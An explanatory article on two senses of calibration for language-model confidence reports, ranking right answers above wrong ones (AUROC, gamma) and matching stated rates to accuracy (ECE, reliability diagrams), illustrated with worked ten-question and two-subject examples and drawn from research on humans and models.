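# Two senses of calibration for language models: ranking outcomes and matching frequencies

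## What a confidence report is and the two things it can get right

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to answer written prompts, producing each answer one fragment, or token, at a time. Some of its answers are wrong, and the wrong ones often read as fluently as the right ones. Researchers therefore also ask for a confidence report, which is an indication of how likely the model is to be right. Software can use the report to pass a question to a stronger model when confidence is low, for instance, and people can use it to decide which answers to check. Researchers usually call the quality of these reports calibration, an older term from statistics.

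A confidence report can correctly indicate which items a model will get right, how many it will get right, or both. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), for example, a model assigns a probability of success to each of a list of open conjectures in geometric analysis. To decide where to start, a mathematician needs only a good order, with the solvable conjectures near the top. Estimating how many proofs to expect requires the probabilities themselves to be accurate, because even a perfect order doesn't provide that number. If accurate probabilities average 0.5 over 80 conjectures, about 40 proofs should follow.

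Discriminatory calibration is how well confidence scores rank items the model gets right above items it gets wrong. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right item has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Frequency calibration is how closely stated rates or probabilities match the share of items the model gets right. Researchers mostly measure it with expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

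### Items, outcomes and scores

An item is one question or task given to the model. Its outcome is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it does not. The base rate is the model's accuracy on a set of items, so it depends on both the model and the set. The same model can have a base rate of 0.9 on easy trivia and 0.2 on olympiad mathematics.

A confidence score is any number attached to an item that is meant to indicate how likely the model is to be right. It need not be a probability. For example, the number of hedging words in the model's reply, with the sign reversed, could rank items usefully, but a score of minus three can't be a rate. Any score can therefore have discriminatory calibration, while frequency calibration applies only to scores we can read as rates or probabilities.

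Outcomes have a complication of their own. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much), and the same model may get the same item right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, accordingly separate the correctness of one response from the model's expected accuracy on the item *x*:

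μ(*x*) = P(a response sampled for *x* is correct)

Sampling 100 responses and counting the right ones gives an estimate of μ. The best possible score depends on whether a report is about the item or about one particular response. Suppose 70 of the 100 responses are right. The ideal score for the item is then 0.7, but the ideal score for a particular response is 1 or 0, because that response is already either correct or not. A score of 0.7 for the item is not in itself an error if the model then gets the item wrong. Below, an outcome is the result of a single attempt unless the text says otherwise.

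### Where a score comes from

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) is an early paper on self-evaluation by language models. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters and defined two scores that later work still uses. To compute one of them, P(True), the model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to the "true" option. Showing the model five sampled answers to the question before asking about one of them improved its judgements on short-answer tasks.

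Their other score, P(IK), for "I know", estimates from the question alone how likely the model is to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output, called a value head, to the model and trained the two together to make this prediction. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the head learned to output about two thirds. They caution that a value head might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether this model can answer it. They also credit the researcher Owain Evans with a problem case. A model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks numbers at random, so its apparent P(IK) will be 0.75 even though it can't tell which numbers are composite.

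Five kinds of score recur in the literature, and they differ in cost and in the access to the model that they require.

The simplest confidence report is a yes/no self-prediction. The prompt asks the model whether it can do the item, and yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, collected such judgements from 20 models on six benchmarks. They preferred yes/no judgements to graded scales partly because models from different companies use graded scales differently.

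A stated percentage carries more detail. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It includes a prompt for a best guess and the percentage chance that the guess is correct. Kadavath and colleagues had tried training a model to write percentages in steps of ten, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the value head. Written reports have since become common because many commercial models are available only through interfaces that do not reveal token probabilities.

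P(True), as above, is the probability of the token "true" for the model's own answer. Yang and colleagues leave out the answer and instead ask the model whether it can answer the question correctly, then take the probability of the token "Yes".

Agreement among repeated samples measures confidence without a self-report. If the model answers an item ten times and seven of the answers are equivalent, the score is 0.7. This method takes a lot of compute because each item needs several full answers, and a model that makes the same mistake all ten times still scores 1.

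A probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numerical state of the network as it processes the question, and it outputs a score. Yang and colleagues report that running their linear probes takes less compute than producing a single token. Probes require access to the model's internals, so people who can only send prompts to a company's server can't use them.

Different kinds of score can disagree about the same item, partly because a token probability may not be an estimate of the chance of being right. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue this in *Express Your Doubts* with the example of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A model maximises its accuracy by answering "heads" on every toss, so training for accuracy pushes the probability of the token "heads" towards 1, although that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. A model can still report the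 correct figure by writing "60 per cent". They conclude that explicit reports are the sound way to get probabilities from a model without a separately trained estimator. The same pressure plausibly affects P(True), since a model trained to give the best verdict would put nearly all its probability on "true" whenever that is the more likely option.

That argument concerns what the number means. Only testing can show whether the percentages models write are any good, and the results for one kind of score do not carry over to another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, ask evaluators to name the signal they are testing, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated written ones, or the reverse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about verbal, numerical and token-based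 confidence.

### Before the attempt and after it

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish in-advance confidence, which the model gives before it attempts an item, from after-the-fact confidence, which it gives about an answer it has already produced. Someone deciding whether to start a long or costly task needs the in-advance kind.

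*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) collects a confidence report both before and after the model answers each item. The first prompt shows only the question, tells the model not to try to solve it, and asks for the likelihood of success from 0 to 100 per cent. The model then solves the item under a separate prompt that doesn't mention confidence. A final prompt shows the question and the answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. The second report is based on more information, but it requires the model to generate a full answer first. If the user wants the answer anyway, the only extra step is one short query.

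Kale calls the early report a Feeling-of-Knowing and the late one a Judgement-of-Learning, which may mislead readers who know these terms from psychology. In research on humans, according to the review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, both terms refer to predictions about what a person will later be able to recall, while a judgement about a choice already made is called a retrospective confidence judgement.

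Moran and Whiting add a counterfactual judgement, which doesn't fit neatly into either category. For items that the model got right with helpful context, such as a background paragraph, they ask whether it could have got them right without that context. Their prospective judgements are ordinary in-advance reports. They tell the model that extra context exists but don't show it, and the model predicts whether it can answer correctly without it.

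With reasoning models, it is harder to separate confidence reports made before answering from those made after. These models write out their working before they reply, often hidden from the user, so they can solve the task there and report the result as a prediction. Barkan and colleagues prevented this on single-step coding tasks by setting the budget for hidden reasoning to zero. Moran and Whiting built a rule-based detector for it, which scores a reply on features such as mathematical notation, numbered steps and length. They found that reasoning models often worked out the answers to mathematics problems when asked whether they could. Such a report is in substance made after answering, even if the prompt asked for a prediction. A user who only wants a good score may not mind, but the report no longer saves the computation needed to solve the task, and it is weak evidence that the model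 can assess its abilities without using them.

### Two yes-rates

Yes/no reports produce two different rates, and confusing them causes problems. If we ask a model about 100 different items, once each, and it answers yes to 80, its yes-rate is 0.8. This is a single number for the whole set, so we can compare it directly with the base rate but cannot use it to rank the items.

If a model is asked about a single item 20 times with some randomness switched on, and 15 of the replies are yes, that item's share of yeses is 0.75. Another item might get 4 yeses out of 20, or 0.2. Because these shares differ between items, they can serve as confidence scores. Moran and Whiting compute the share of items rated yes for each model on each benchmark. For a few representative models, they also repeat the same confidence question 20 times and test how well the share of yeses predicts correctness.

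When the confidence question is repeated for an item, the share of yeses measures how consistently the model claims it can answer the item, while agreement among repeated answers measures how consistently it answers the item. In this report, "yes-rate" on its own means the share of items that get a yes.

### What other authors call the two senses

Moran and Whiting named the "discriminatory" and "frequency" senses of calibration, and they use the word "calibration" for the discriminatory sense throughout their paper. Most authors use it only for the frequency sense and call the other discrimination or resolution. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, for example, call a predictor calibrated if a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct, and say that AUROC measures ranking "rather than calibration". Kadavath and colleagues had already described AUROC in 2022 as "indifferent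 to calibration". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of ranking, uses the word "calibration" only where it reports accuracy at each confidence level.

Psychologists drew the same distinction for human confidence, and work on models has adopted some of their terms. Fleming and Lau's *How to measure metacognition* (2014), a standard reference on how closely confidence follows accuracy from trial to trial, uses the term "metacognitive sensitivity". Metacognition is the ability to assess one's own thinking. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) applies "metacognitive sensitivity" to language models and pairs it with "metacognitive calibration". *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the ranking sense "metacognitive discrimination". Other psychology papers, such as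 *Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task*, use "resolution" for relative accuracy and "calibration" for absolute accuracy.

Readers can't tell from a familiar term alone which statistic an author computed. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* defines resolution as a correlation between confidence and performance, and discrimination as a person's average confidence when right minus their average confidence when wrong. Unlike AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidence values, this measure of discrimination also depends on their size.

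"Discriminatory" here means telling right outcomes from wrong ones and has nothing to do with unfair treatment of people. "Frequency" means how often the model is right among items with a given stated rate. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* uses "frequency" differently. It puts the same question to a model 100 times and takes how often an answer recurs as the model's confidence in that answer. In the terms used here, that recurrence is a confidence score, and the score has good frequency calibration if answers that turn up in, say, 70 per cent of the samples are right 70 per cent of the time.

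Frequency calibration does not require a score for every item. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes testing it in people either by asking for a judgement after each response or by asking once for the percentage they think they got right overall. Someone who guesses 75 per cent and scores 75 per cent counts as calibrated under either method. A single overall guess does not rank the items, so discriminatory calibration always needs item-level scores.

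### A ten-question example

This section uses one example for all the measures. A model answers ten questions and gets six right, so the base rate is 0.6. Three reporters, F, O and Y, attach confidence reports to these same ten answers, so they can differ only in the confidence they report.

| Questions | Outcome | Reporter F | Reporter O | Reporter Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | right (1) | 0.6 | 0.99 | yes |
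| 3–6 | right (1) | 0.6 | 0.99 | no |
| 7–10 | wrong (0) | 0.6 | 0.92 | yes |

Reporter F gives 0.6 every time. Reporter O gives 0.99 on the six right answers and 0.92 on the four wrong ones. Reporter Y gives only a yes or a no, and it gives a yes on two of the right answers and all four wrong ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model like Reporter F that always predicts with confidence 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time, and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes one that reports 90 per cent on every trial and is right on 90 per cent of them. Reporters O and Y are more extreme than most real models. Ten questions are far too few to estimate anything about an actual system, but they let a reader check every figure by hand.

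## Discriminatory calibration as the ranking of outcomes

Suppose a model gets at least one item in a set right and at least one wrong. Its confidence scores have perfect discriminatory calibration on that set if every right item has a higher score than every wrong item. They have none if a randomly chosen right item is no more likely than a randomly chosen wrong item to have the higher score. Discriminatory calibration doesn't depend on the order of two right items or on the distance between any two scores.

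### Comparing every right item with every wrong one

AUROC puts a number on this. Pair each right item with each wrong one. A pair earns one point if the right item has the higher score, half a point if the scores are equal, and nothing if the wrong item has the higher score. AUROC is the average number of points per pair. If s⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen right item and s⁻ the score of a randomly chosen wrong one, then

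AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

The ten-question example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs.

| Reporter | Right item higher | Tie | Wrong item higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (always 0.6) | 0 | 24 | 0 | 12/24 = 0.5 |
| O (0.99 or 0.92) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24/24 = 1.0 |
| Y (yes or no) | 0 | 8 | 16 | 4/24 = 0.167 |

Yes/no reports allow a shortcut. Let H be the hit rate, the share of right items that get a yes, and let C be the correct-rejection rate, the share of wrong items that get a no. A pair earns the full point when the right item has a yes and the wrong item has a no, which happens in a fraction HC of pairs. The two items tie when both have a yes, in a fraction H(1 − C), or both have a no, in a fraction (1 − H)C. Therefore

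AUROC = HC + ½[H(1 − C) + (1 − H)C] = ½(H + C)

For Reporter Y, H is 2/6 and C is 0/4, so the average is again 0.167. A model that answers yes every time has H = 1 and C = 0, so its average is 0.5 regardless of its accuracy.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the scores tend to rank outcomes in the wrong order. Swapping Y's yeses and noes would raise its AUROC to 0.833, so a user who knew to swap them would learn more from Y than from F.

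### The ROC curve and the accuracy-rejection curve

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and items with scores at or above the threshold count as confident. The hit rate, on the vertical axis, is the share of right items that count as confident. The false-alarm rate, on the horizontal axis, is the share of wrong items that count as confident. As the threshold falls from above the highest score to the lowest score, the points run from the bottom left corner to the top right, and straight lines join them. A four-point confidence scale, as Fleming and Lau describe, has three possible thresholds between its levels.

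Reporter O's curve goes straight up the left side and then across the top, so the area under it is 1. Reporter F has only one score, so its curve is the diagonal, with an area of 0.5. Reporter Y's curve runs from the bottom left corner to the point where the false-alarm rate is 1 and the hit rate is one third, then straight up. The triangle under it has an area of 1/6.

Each wrong item in the example takes up a quarter of the horizontal axis, and the curve's average height over that quarter is the share of right items that score higher than that wrong item, with ties counting half. These areas therefore equal the pair averages in the table.

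An accuracy-rejection curve uses the same ordering but comes closer to what a user experiences. It plots the model's accuracy on the remaining items as the lowest-scored ones are dropped, starting from the full set. With Reporter O, accuracy rises from 0.6 to 1.0 once the four lowest-scored answers are dropped. F's scores give no reason to drop one answer rather than another, so accuracy stays at 0.6 on average. The four answers that Y labels "no" are all right, so dropping them lowers accuracy on the other six to 0.33.

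Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, draw a related curve showing that this kind of filtering can discard many right answers even when the AUROC is well above chance. They simulated a model with a 25 per cent error rate and confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5 per cent by withholding low-confidence answers meant losing 52 per cent of the right answers, or 39 of the 75 right answers in every 100. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28 per cent, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

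The two curves respond differently to the base rate. Suppose we add four more wrong answers to the example, with the same reports as the first four. The base rate falls from 0.6 to 6/14, or 0.43, and every accuracy-rejection curve starts lower. All three AUROCs stay the same, because the scores are distributed as before among right answers and among wrong answers. Medical statisticians value this property too. In *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022) describe the area as independent of the proportion of sick people in the sample. They also report doubts about its use in clinics, because it doesn't directly give the share of patients a test classifies correctly.

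The base rate does affect how precisely we can estimate AUROC. If a model gets 95 of 100 items right, each of the five wrong items determines a fifth of the AUROC, so moving one of them from the lowest score to the highest lowers it by 0.2. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which measured AUROC by subject area for 33 models, also warns that the estimates are less precise in areas where models make few errors.

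### Why the scale of the scores doesn't matter

AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing change of the scores. If we replace every score s with g(s), where g is strictly increasing, then for any two items g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂, and g(s₁) = g(s₂) exactly when s₁ = s₂. Every pair of a right and a wrong item still earns the same points, so the average of those points, which is the AUROC, doesn't change. The ROC curve doesn't change either, because the threshold g(t) on the new scores selects the same items as the threshold t on the old ones.

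Squaring Reporter O's scores, for example, turns 0.99 and 0.92 into about 0.98 and 0.85 and leaves its AUROC at 1.0. Rounding to the nearest whole number is not strictly increasing. It turns both scores into 1, so every pair becomes a tie and AUROC drops to 0.5.

Because AUROC depends only on how scores rank answers, it is suitable for scores that are not probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare two confidence scores, the percentage a model writes and the agreement among its repeated answers. Written percentages are often on the wrong scale, and the possible values of an agreement score depend on the number of samples. With two samples, the share that match the majority answer can only be 0.5 or 1. A measure that treated these scores as probabilities would partly reflect how many samples were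 drawn.

It also means that recalibration with a strictly increasing map can't improve a ranking. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) applied five recalibration methods to 21 classifiers for tables of data rather than text. On average, each method changed AUROC by less than one per cent. Small changes are possible because some methods map different scores to the same value, and because setting data aside for recalibration left less for training the classifiers.

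### Two subjects in one pool

Suppose a benchmark has 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions. In history, the model gets 90 right and always reports a confidence of 0.9. In chemistry, it gets 30 right and always reports 0.3. All the scores within each subject are equal, so AUROC is 0.5 in both.

The whole benchmark has 120 right items and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong item. In 6,300 pairs, the right item is from history, the wrong one is from chemistry, and the right one has the higher score. In 300 pairs, the right item is from chemistry, the wrong one is from history, and the right one has the lower score. The other 3,000 pairs are within one subject and are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600, or 0.81. This is near the top of the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in published results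 on factual questions, even though the model's scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones within a subject.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula for the split:

AUROC(pooled) = λ AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both items come from the same group, which in the example is 3,000/9,600, or 0.31. The within-subject part is 0.5 and the between-subject part is 6,300/6,600, or 0.95, so the pooled figure is high only because of the between-subject part.

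Pooling can reverse a comparison between two methods, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out. Suppose a second score has an AUROC of 0.7 in both history and chemistry, and its values for right items have the same distribution in both subjects, as do its values for wrong items. Its pooled AUROC is then also 0.7. This is higher than the AUROC of the constant reports within each subject, but lower than their 0.81 on the benchmark as a whole.

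The AUROC of 0.81 still correctly describes the whole set. Someone who has all 200 answers and time to check half of them should check the chemistry answers, and the scores lead to that choice. But the scores don't help a chemist decide which chemistry answers to check. A pooled AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without the AUROC for each subject, or at least the AUROC of a baseline that uses only each subject's accuracy. In this example, the baseline would also score 0.81.

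Dividing questions by subject only partly separates them by difficulty, because each subject has both easy and hard questions. Psychologists faced the same problem in studying human memory. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) compared people's feeling of knowing an answer with the general difficulty of the question as predictors of their memory performance. This comparison tests whether people have private information about their own knowledge or only a sense of which questions are hard. A similar test for a language model would check whether its confidence predicts its outcomes better than other models' accuracy on the same questions does.

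### Ranking questions and ranking answers to one question

If a model answers the same question several times, the groups in the formula can be single questions. A score that depends only on the question then has a within-question AUROC of 0.5, because all the answers to a question tie. These ties barely affect the pooled AUROC, because few of the right-wrong pairs come from the same question. With 100 questions and ten answers to each, five right and five wrong, only one per cent do.

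Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, needed scores that could rank answers to the same question. Their method samples several answers, asks the model to rate each one, and takes a vote weighted by the ratings. They show how ordinary tests of confidence can mislead here with a hypothetical model that is right 95 per cent of the time on easy questions and 5 per cent of the time on hard ones. If it gives every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05, its scores separate easy questions from hard ones very well but are useless in the vote, because all answers to the same question get the same weight.

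Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measured within-question discrimination, the share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question in which the right answer has the higher score. Across nine models and four datasets, P(True) did best of the four kinds of score they tested, at 62.3 per cent, and a plain yes/no rating did worst, at 52.2 per cent. The four scores ranked in the same order by how much computation the weighted vote saved. On average, a vote among ten answers weighted by P(True) was as accurate as an unweighted vote among 18.6 answers, compared with 11.1 for the yes/no rating.

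Token probabilities are also better at ranking questions than at ranking answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four measures of how concentrated a model's token probabilities are, using five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. To test how well the measures rank questions, the paper paired questions that a model answers correctly at different rates and counted how often the question with the higher rate also had the higher average score. In every model, all four measures did better at this than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four were close to chance at the latter.

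The opening tokens of a response already showed how hard the question was, while the weaker signal about whether the answer was right came mostly near the end. Zhou and colleagues used the early tokens to decide how many answers to sample and the late tokens to weight the votes. This cut generated tokens by 82.4 per cent compared with always sampling 256 answers, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.71 to 79.54 per cent. Most of the reduction came from the early signal, and the benefit of weighting votes varied from model to model.

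However, a good ranking doesn't guarantee that a weighted vote will pick the right answer. In another example from the same paper, four of five answers give the same wrong result with a score of 1 each, and the fifth is right with a score of 2. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0, but the wrong result wins by 4 to 2. If the right answer had a score of 5 instead, it would win by 5 to 4 with the same AUROC. The vote depends on the size of the scores, which AUROC doesn't measure, so AUROC doesn't help in choosing the weights.

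Definitions of within-question ranking also vary. Taubenfeld and colleagues pool all same-question pairs, so a question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers contributes 225 pairs, while a question with 29 right and one wrong contributes 29. Zhou and colleagues compute an AUROC for each question and weight the questions equally. Both methods must exclude questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, and within-question ranking can't be measured on a benchmark with only one answer per question.

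### Sensitivity and bias in psychology

Psychologists had to choose among measures of ranking long before language models existed. Nelson (1984) reviewed eight of them in *A comparison of current measures of the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions* and favoured the Goodman-Kruskal gamma correlation. According to *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (2008), his review is largely why gamma became the standard index of relative accuracy, or resolution, in research on judgements of learning.

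Gamma uses the same pairs as AUROC but ignores ties. To compute it, take the number of pairs in which the right item has the higher score, subtract the number in which the wrong item does, and divide the difference by the sum of the two numbers. Without ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it runs from −1 to 1 with chance at 0. With ties, gamma and 2 × AUROC − 1 can differ a lot. Reporter Y has a gamma of −1, although 2 × AUROC − 1 is only −0.67, and for Reporter F gamma is zero divided by zero.

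Fleming and Lau separate metacognitive sensitivity, their term for the ranking sense, from metacognitive bias, the general tendency to report high or low confidence, because people can differ in one while being equal in the other. A modest person and a boastful person may be equally good at spotting their own mistakes but use different parts of the confidence scale. Researchers who know only that one reports more confidence can't tell whether either is better at spotting mistakes. Gamma doesn't fully solve this problem, because in simulations it shifts with a person's tendency to give high or low ratings.

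They prefer the area under the type 2 ROC curve, as psychologists call it, which is the AUROC used here. (A type 1 curve shows how well a person distinguishes states of the world, such as whether a faint light was on.) By the invariance proof, bias does not affect this area as long as it preserves the order of the ratings. But a person who modestly rates every answer at the bottom of the scale has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever they privately know, and so does a model that writes 95 per cent every time.

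Fleming and Lau add that freedom from bias is an advantage only when there is a reason to exclude bias. In a language model, bias is overconfidence or underconfidence, and users often need to know about it.

### How accuracy affects the measure

Nelson also wanted a measure with no built-in relation to how well people do on the task. Neither AUROC nor gamma meets this condition in general. *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance* (Vuorre and Metcalfe, 2021) illustrates the problem with two students who take a ten-question test with four options per question. Student A knows two answers and guesses the other eight, getting two of those right. Student B knows six answers and guesses the other four, getting one of those right. Both students can tell exactly which answers they know and which they are guessing.

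If each student gives one high score to everything they know and one low score to everything they guess, A's AUROC is 0.75 and B's is 0.93. A's is lower because A has more lucky guesses, which count as right answers with low confidence. In a simulation, Vuorre and Metcalfe found that gamma was unrelated to knowledge when guesses never succeeded, but rose strongly with knowledge when they could. When they tested people, resolution was correlated with performance in a multiple-choice test but not in one where people wrote their own answers.

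Many language-model benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a weaker model may look worse at judging itself for the same reason. The argument assumes that people guess at random when they don't know the answer. Earlier work on a five-option exam found that accuracy at the lowest confidence was below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing. But in the study's own four-option data, the weakest students scored 24.6 per cent at the lowest confidence, almost exactly the 25 per cent expected.

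AUROC also depends on how difficult the task is, and guessing is the extreme case. When a person performs a two-choice task at chance, the right answers are all lucky guesses, so no one could tell them from the wrong ones. As the task gets easier, the two become easier to tell apart, and even an ideal judge's AUROC goes up. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend metacognitive efficiency, which compares a person's sensitivity with what an ideal judge would achieve at the same level of performance. But Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including several corrected for performance, and found many strong dependences on performance but only weak ones on bias. Most of these measures also apply only to tasks with two choices, which excludes most of what people ask language models to do.

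*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* checked for this distortion in models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects. Average accuracy and average AUROC had a correlation of −0.31 across six broad areas, and the correlation within models was close to zero. Accuracy therefore doesn't explain in any simple way why models rank their answers better in some areas than in others, although the mix of items within each area may still matter.

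For someone deciding which of a model's answers to trust, AUROC should reflect lucky guesses, because the scores fail to pick them out. The effect is a confound when researchers use AUROC to measure self-knowledge and compare models of different accuracy. One remedy from psychology is to adjust the difficulty of the task for each participant until all participants perform equally well, then compare AUROC. For language models, that would mean giving the stronger model harder questions of the same kind.

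## Frequency calibration as the match between stated rates and accuracy

Frequency calibration depends on the actual values of a model's confidence scores. Squaring the scores leaves their AUROC unchanged, but it turns a correct 0.6 into an incorrect 0.36. The scores can match the model's accuracy over a whole set of items, at each level of confidence, or on every item.

### Three grades of match

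The weakest grade of frequency calibration is average match, in which a model's mean confidence over a set of items equals its accuracy on that set. For yes/no reports, the mean confidence is the yes-rate. A user who knows a model has average match can estimate how many answers are right, but not which ones.

Level match is stricter. Among the items to which a model gives confidence *p*, a share *p* must be right, and this must hold for every value of *p* that the model uses:

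P(right | score = *p*) = *p*

Most papers that call a model calibrated mean this grade, as Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) do in *Binary Classifier Calibration*.

Item match is the strictest grade. Every item's score must equal μ(*x*), the model's chance of getting that item right on a single attempt.

Item match implies level match, because if many items each have a 0.7 chance of success, about 70 per cent of them will succeed. Level match implies average match, because if confidence equals accuracy at every level, their averages are equal too. Neither implication holds in reverse.

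Reporter Y from the ten-question example has average match without level match. It gives six yeses, and six of the ten answers are right, so its yes-rate equals its accuracy of 0.6. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, level match would require every yes to fall on a right answer and every no on a wrong one. But four of Y's six yeses fall on wrong answers and all four of its noes fall on right ones, so Y is mistaken about eight of the ten answers.

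Reporter F, which always gives 0.6, can have level match without item match. Suppose that over many attempts the model would get each of questions 1–6 right 90 per cent of the time and each of questions 7–10 right 15 per cent of the time. Its long-run accuracy is then 0.6, which matches F's reports, but no question has a 0.6 chance of success. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that two forecasters with level match can disagree about the same day. One may give a 60 per cent chance of rain and the other 30 per cent, and both can be calibrated because each figure is the frequency of rain over a different group of days.

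Level match also depends on the set of items. In the earlier two-subject benchmark, the model answers 90 of 100 history questions and 30 of 100 chemistry questions correctly. A constant report of 0.6 has level match on the whole benchmark, but it is 0.3 too low in history and 0.3 too high in chemistry. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring level match within each of many chosen groups. Item match holds for any set of items chosen without looking at the outcomes.

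Gopalan and Hu prove that if scores have level match, a user who has only the score can do no better on average than to treat it as the true probability. In their example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day brings a loss of 0.1, and going without one in the rain brings a loss of 0.9. With calibrated forecasts, the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 10 per cent, as it would be if the forecasts were the true probabilities.

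### What data can check

Average match is the easiest grade to check, because it only requires comparing mean confidence with accuracy. The main obstacle is sampling error. If a model's long-run accuracy is 0.6, its accuracy on 100 items has a standard error of about 0.05, so a gap of 0.05 between its mean confidence and its accuracy on those items would be weak evidence of a mismatch.

Frequency calibration is easy to check when a model uses only a few values and gives each of them to many items. A model that writes percentages in steps of ten has at most eleven levels, and a few thousand items may be enough to estimate accuracy at each. Token probabilities can take so many values that most occur only once, so the measured accuracy at each of those values is 0 or 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, therefore say that frequency calibration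 cannot be calculated exactly from a finite sample when scores are continuous. Researchers instead approximate it by grouping items with similar scores.

Item match is the hardest to check. Gopalan and Hu explain that a forecaster never sees the true probability of an event, only whether it happened. One wet day can't show whether the chance of rain was 60 or 90 per cent.

With language models, researchers can partly get around this problem by running the same item repeatedly. A hundred attempts estimate μ(*x*) with a standard error of at most 0.05. Each item needs a hundred full answers and a way to grade them, so the method is practical for testing a score on a sample of items but not for routine use. It also tests only scores about the item, not scores about a particular answer.

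### The reliability diagram and ECE

A reliability diagram shows how closely a set of confidence scores matches accuracy. Each point represents a bin of items with similar confidence. With ten equal-width bins, for example, one bin covers scores from 0.1 to 0.2. The point's horizontal position is the bin's mean confidence, and its vertical position is the share of the bin's items that are right. If the scores are frequency-calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

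Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number. Take the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the distances, weighting each bin by its share of the items:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / *n*) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here *n* is the number of items, |Bₘ| is the number of items in bin *m*, and acc(Bₘ) and conf(Bₘ) are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. The table below shows this calculation for the three reporters, with a separate bin for each value they use.

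| Reporter and value | Items | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, 0.6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| O, 0.92 | 4 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.368 |
| O, 0.99 | 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Y, no | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.400 |
| Y, yes | 6 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.400 |

F has an ECE of 0, O has 0.374 and Y has 0.8. Nearly all of O's error comes from the four wrong answers it rates at 0.92. For yes/no reports, ECE is the share of items on which the report and the outcome disagree, which is eight out of ten for Y.

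*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) traces the idea of calibration to papers by Murphy and Epstein (1967) and Dawid (1982). *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) credits Foster and Vohra with proposing expected calibration error (ECE) in 1997. Guo and colleagues credit the binned version now in general use to *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015).

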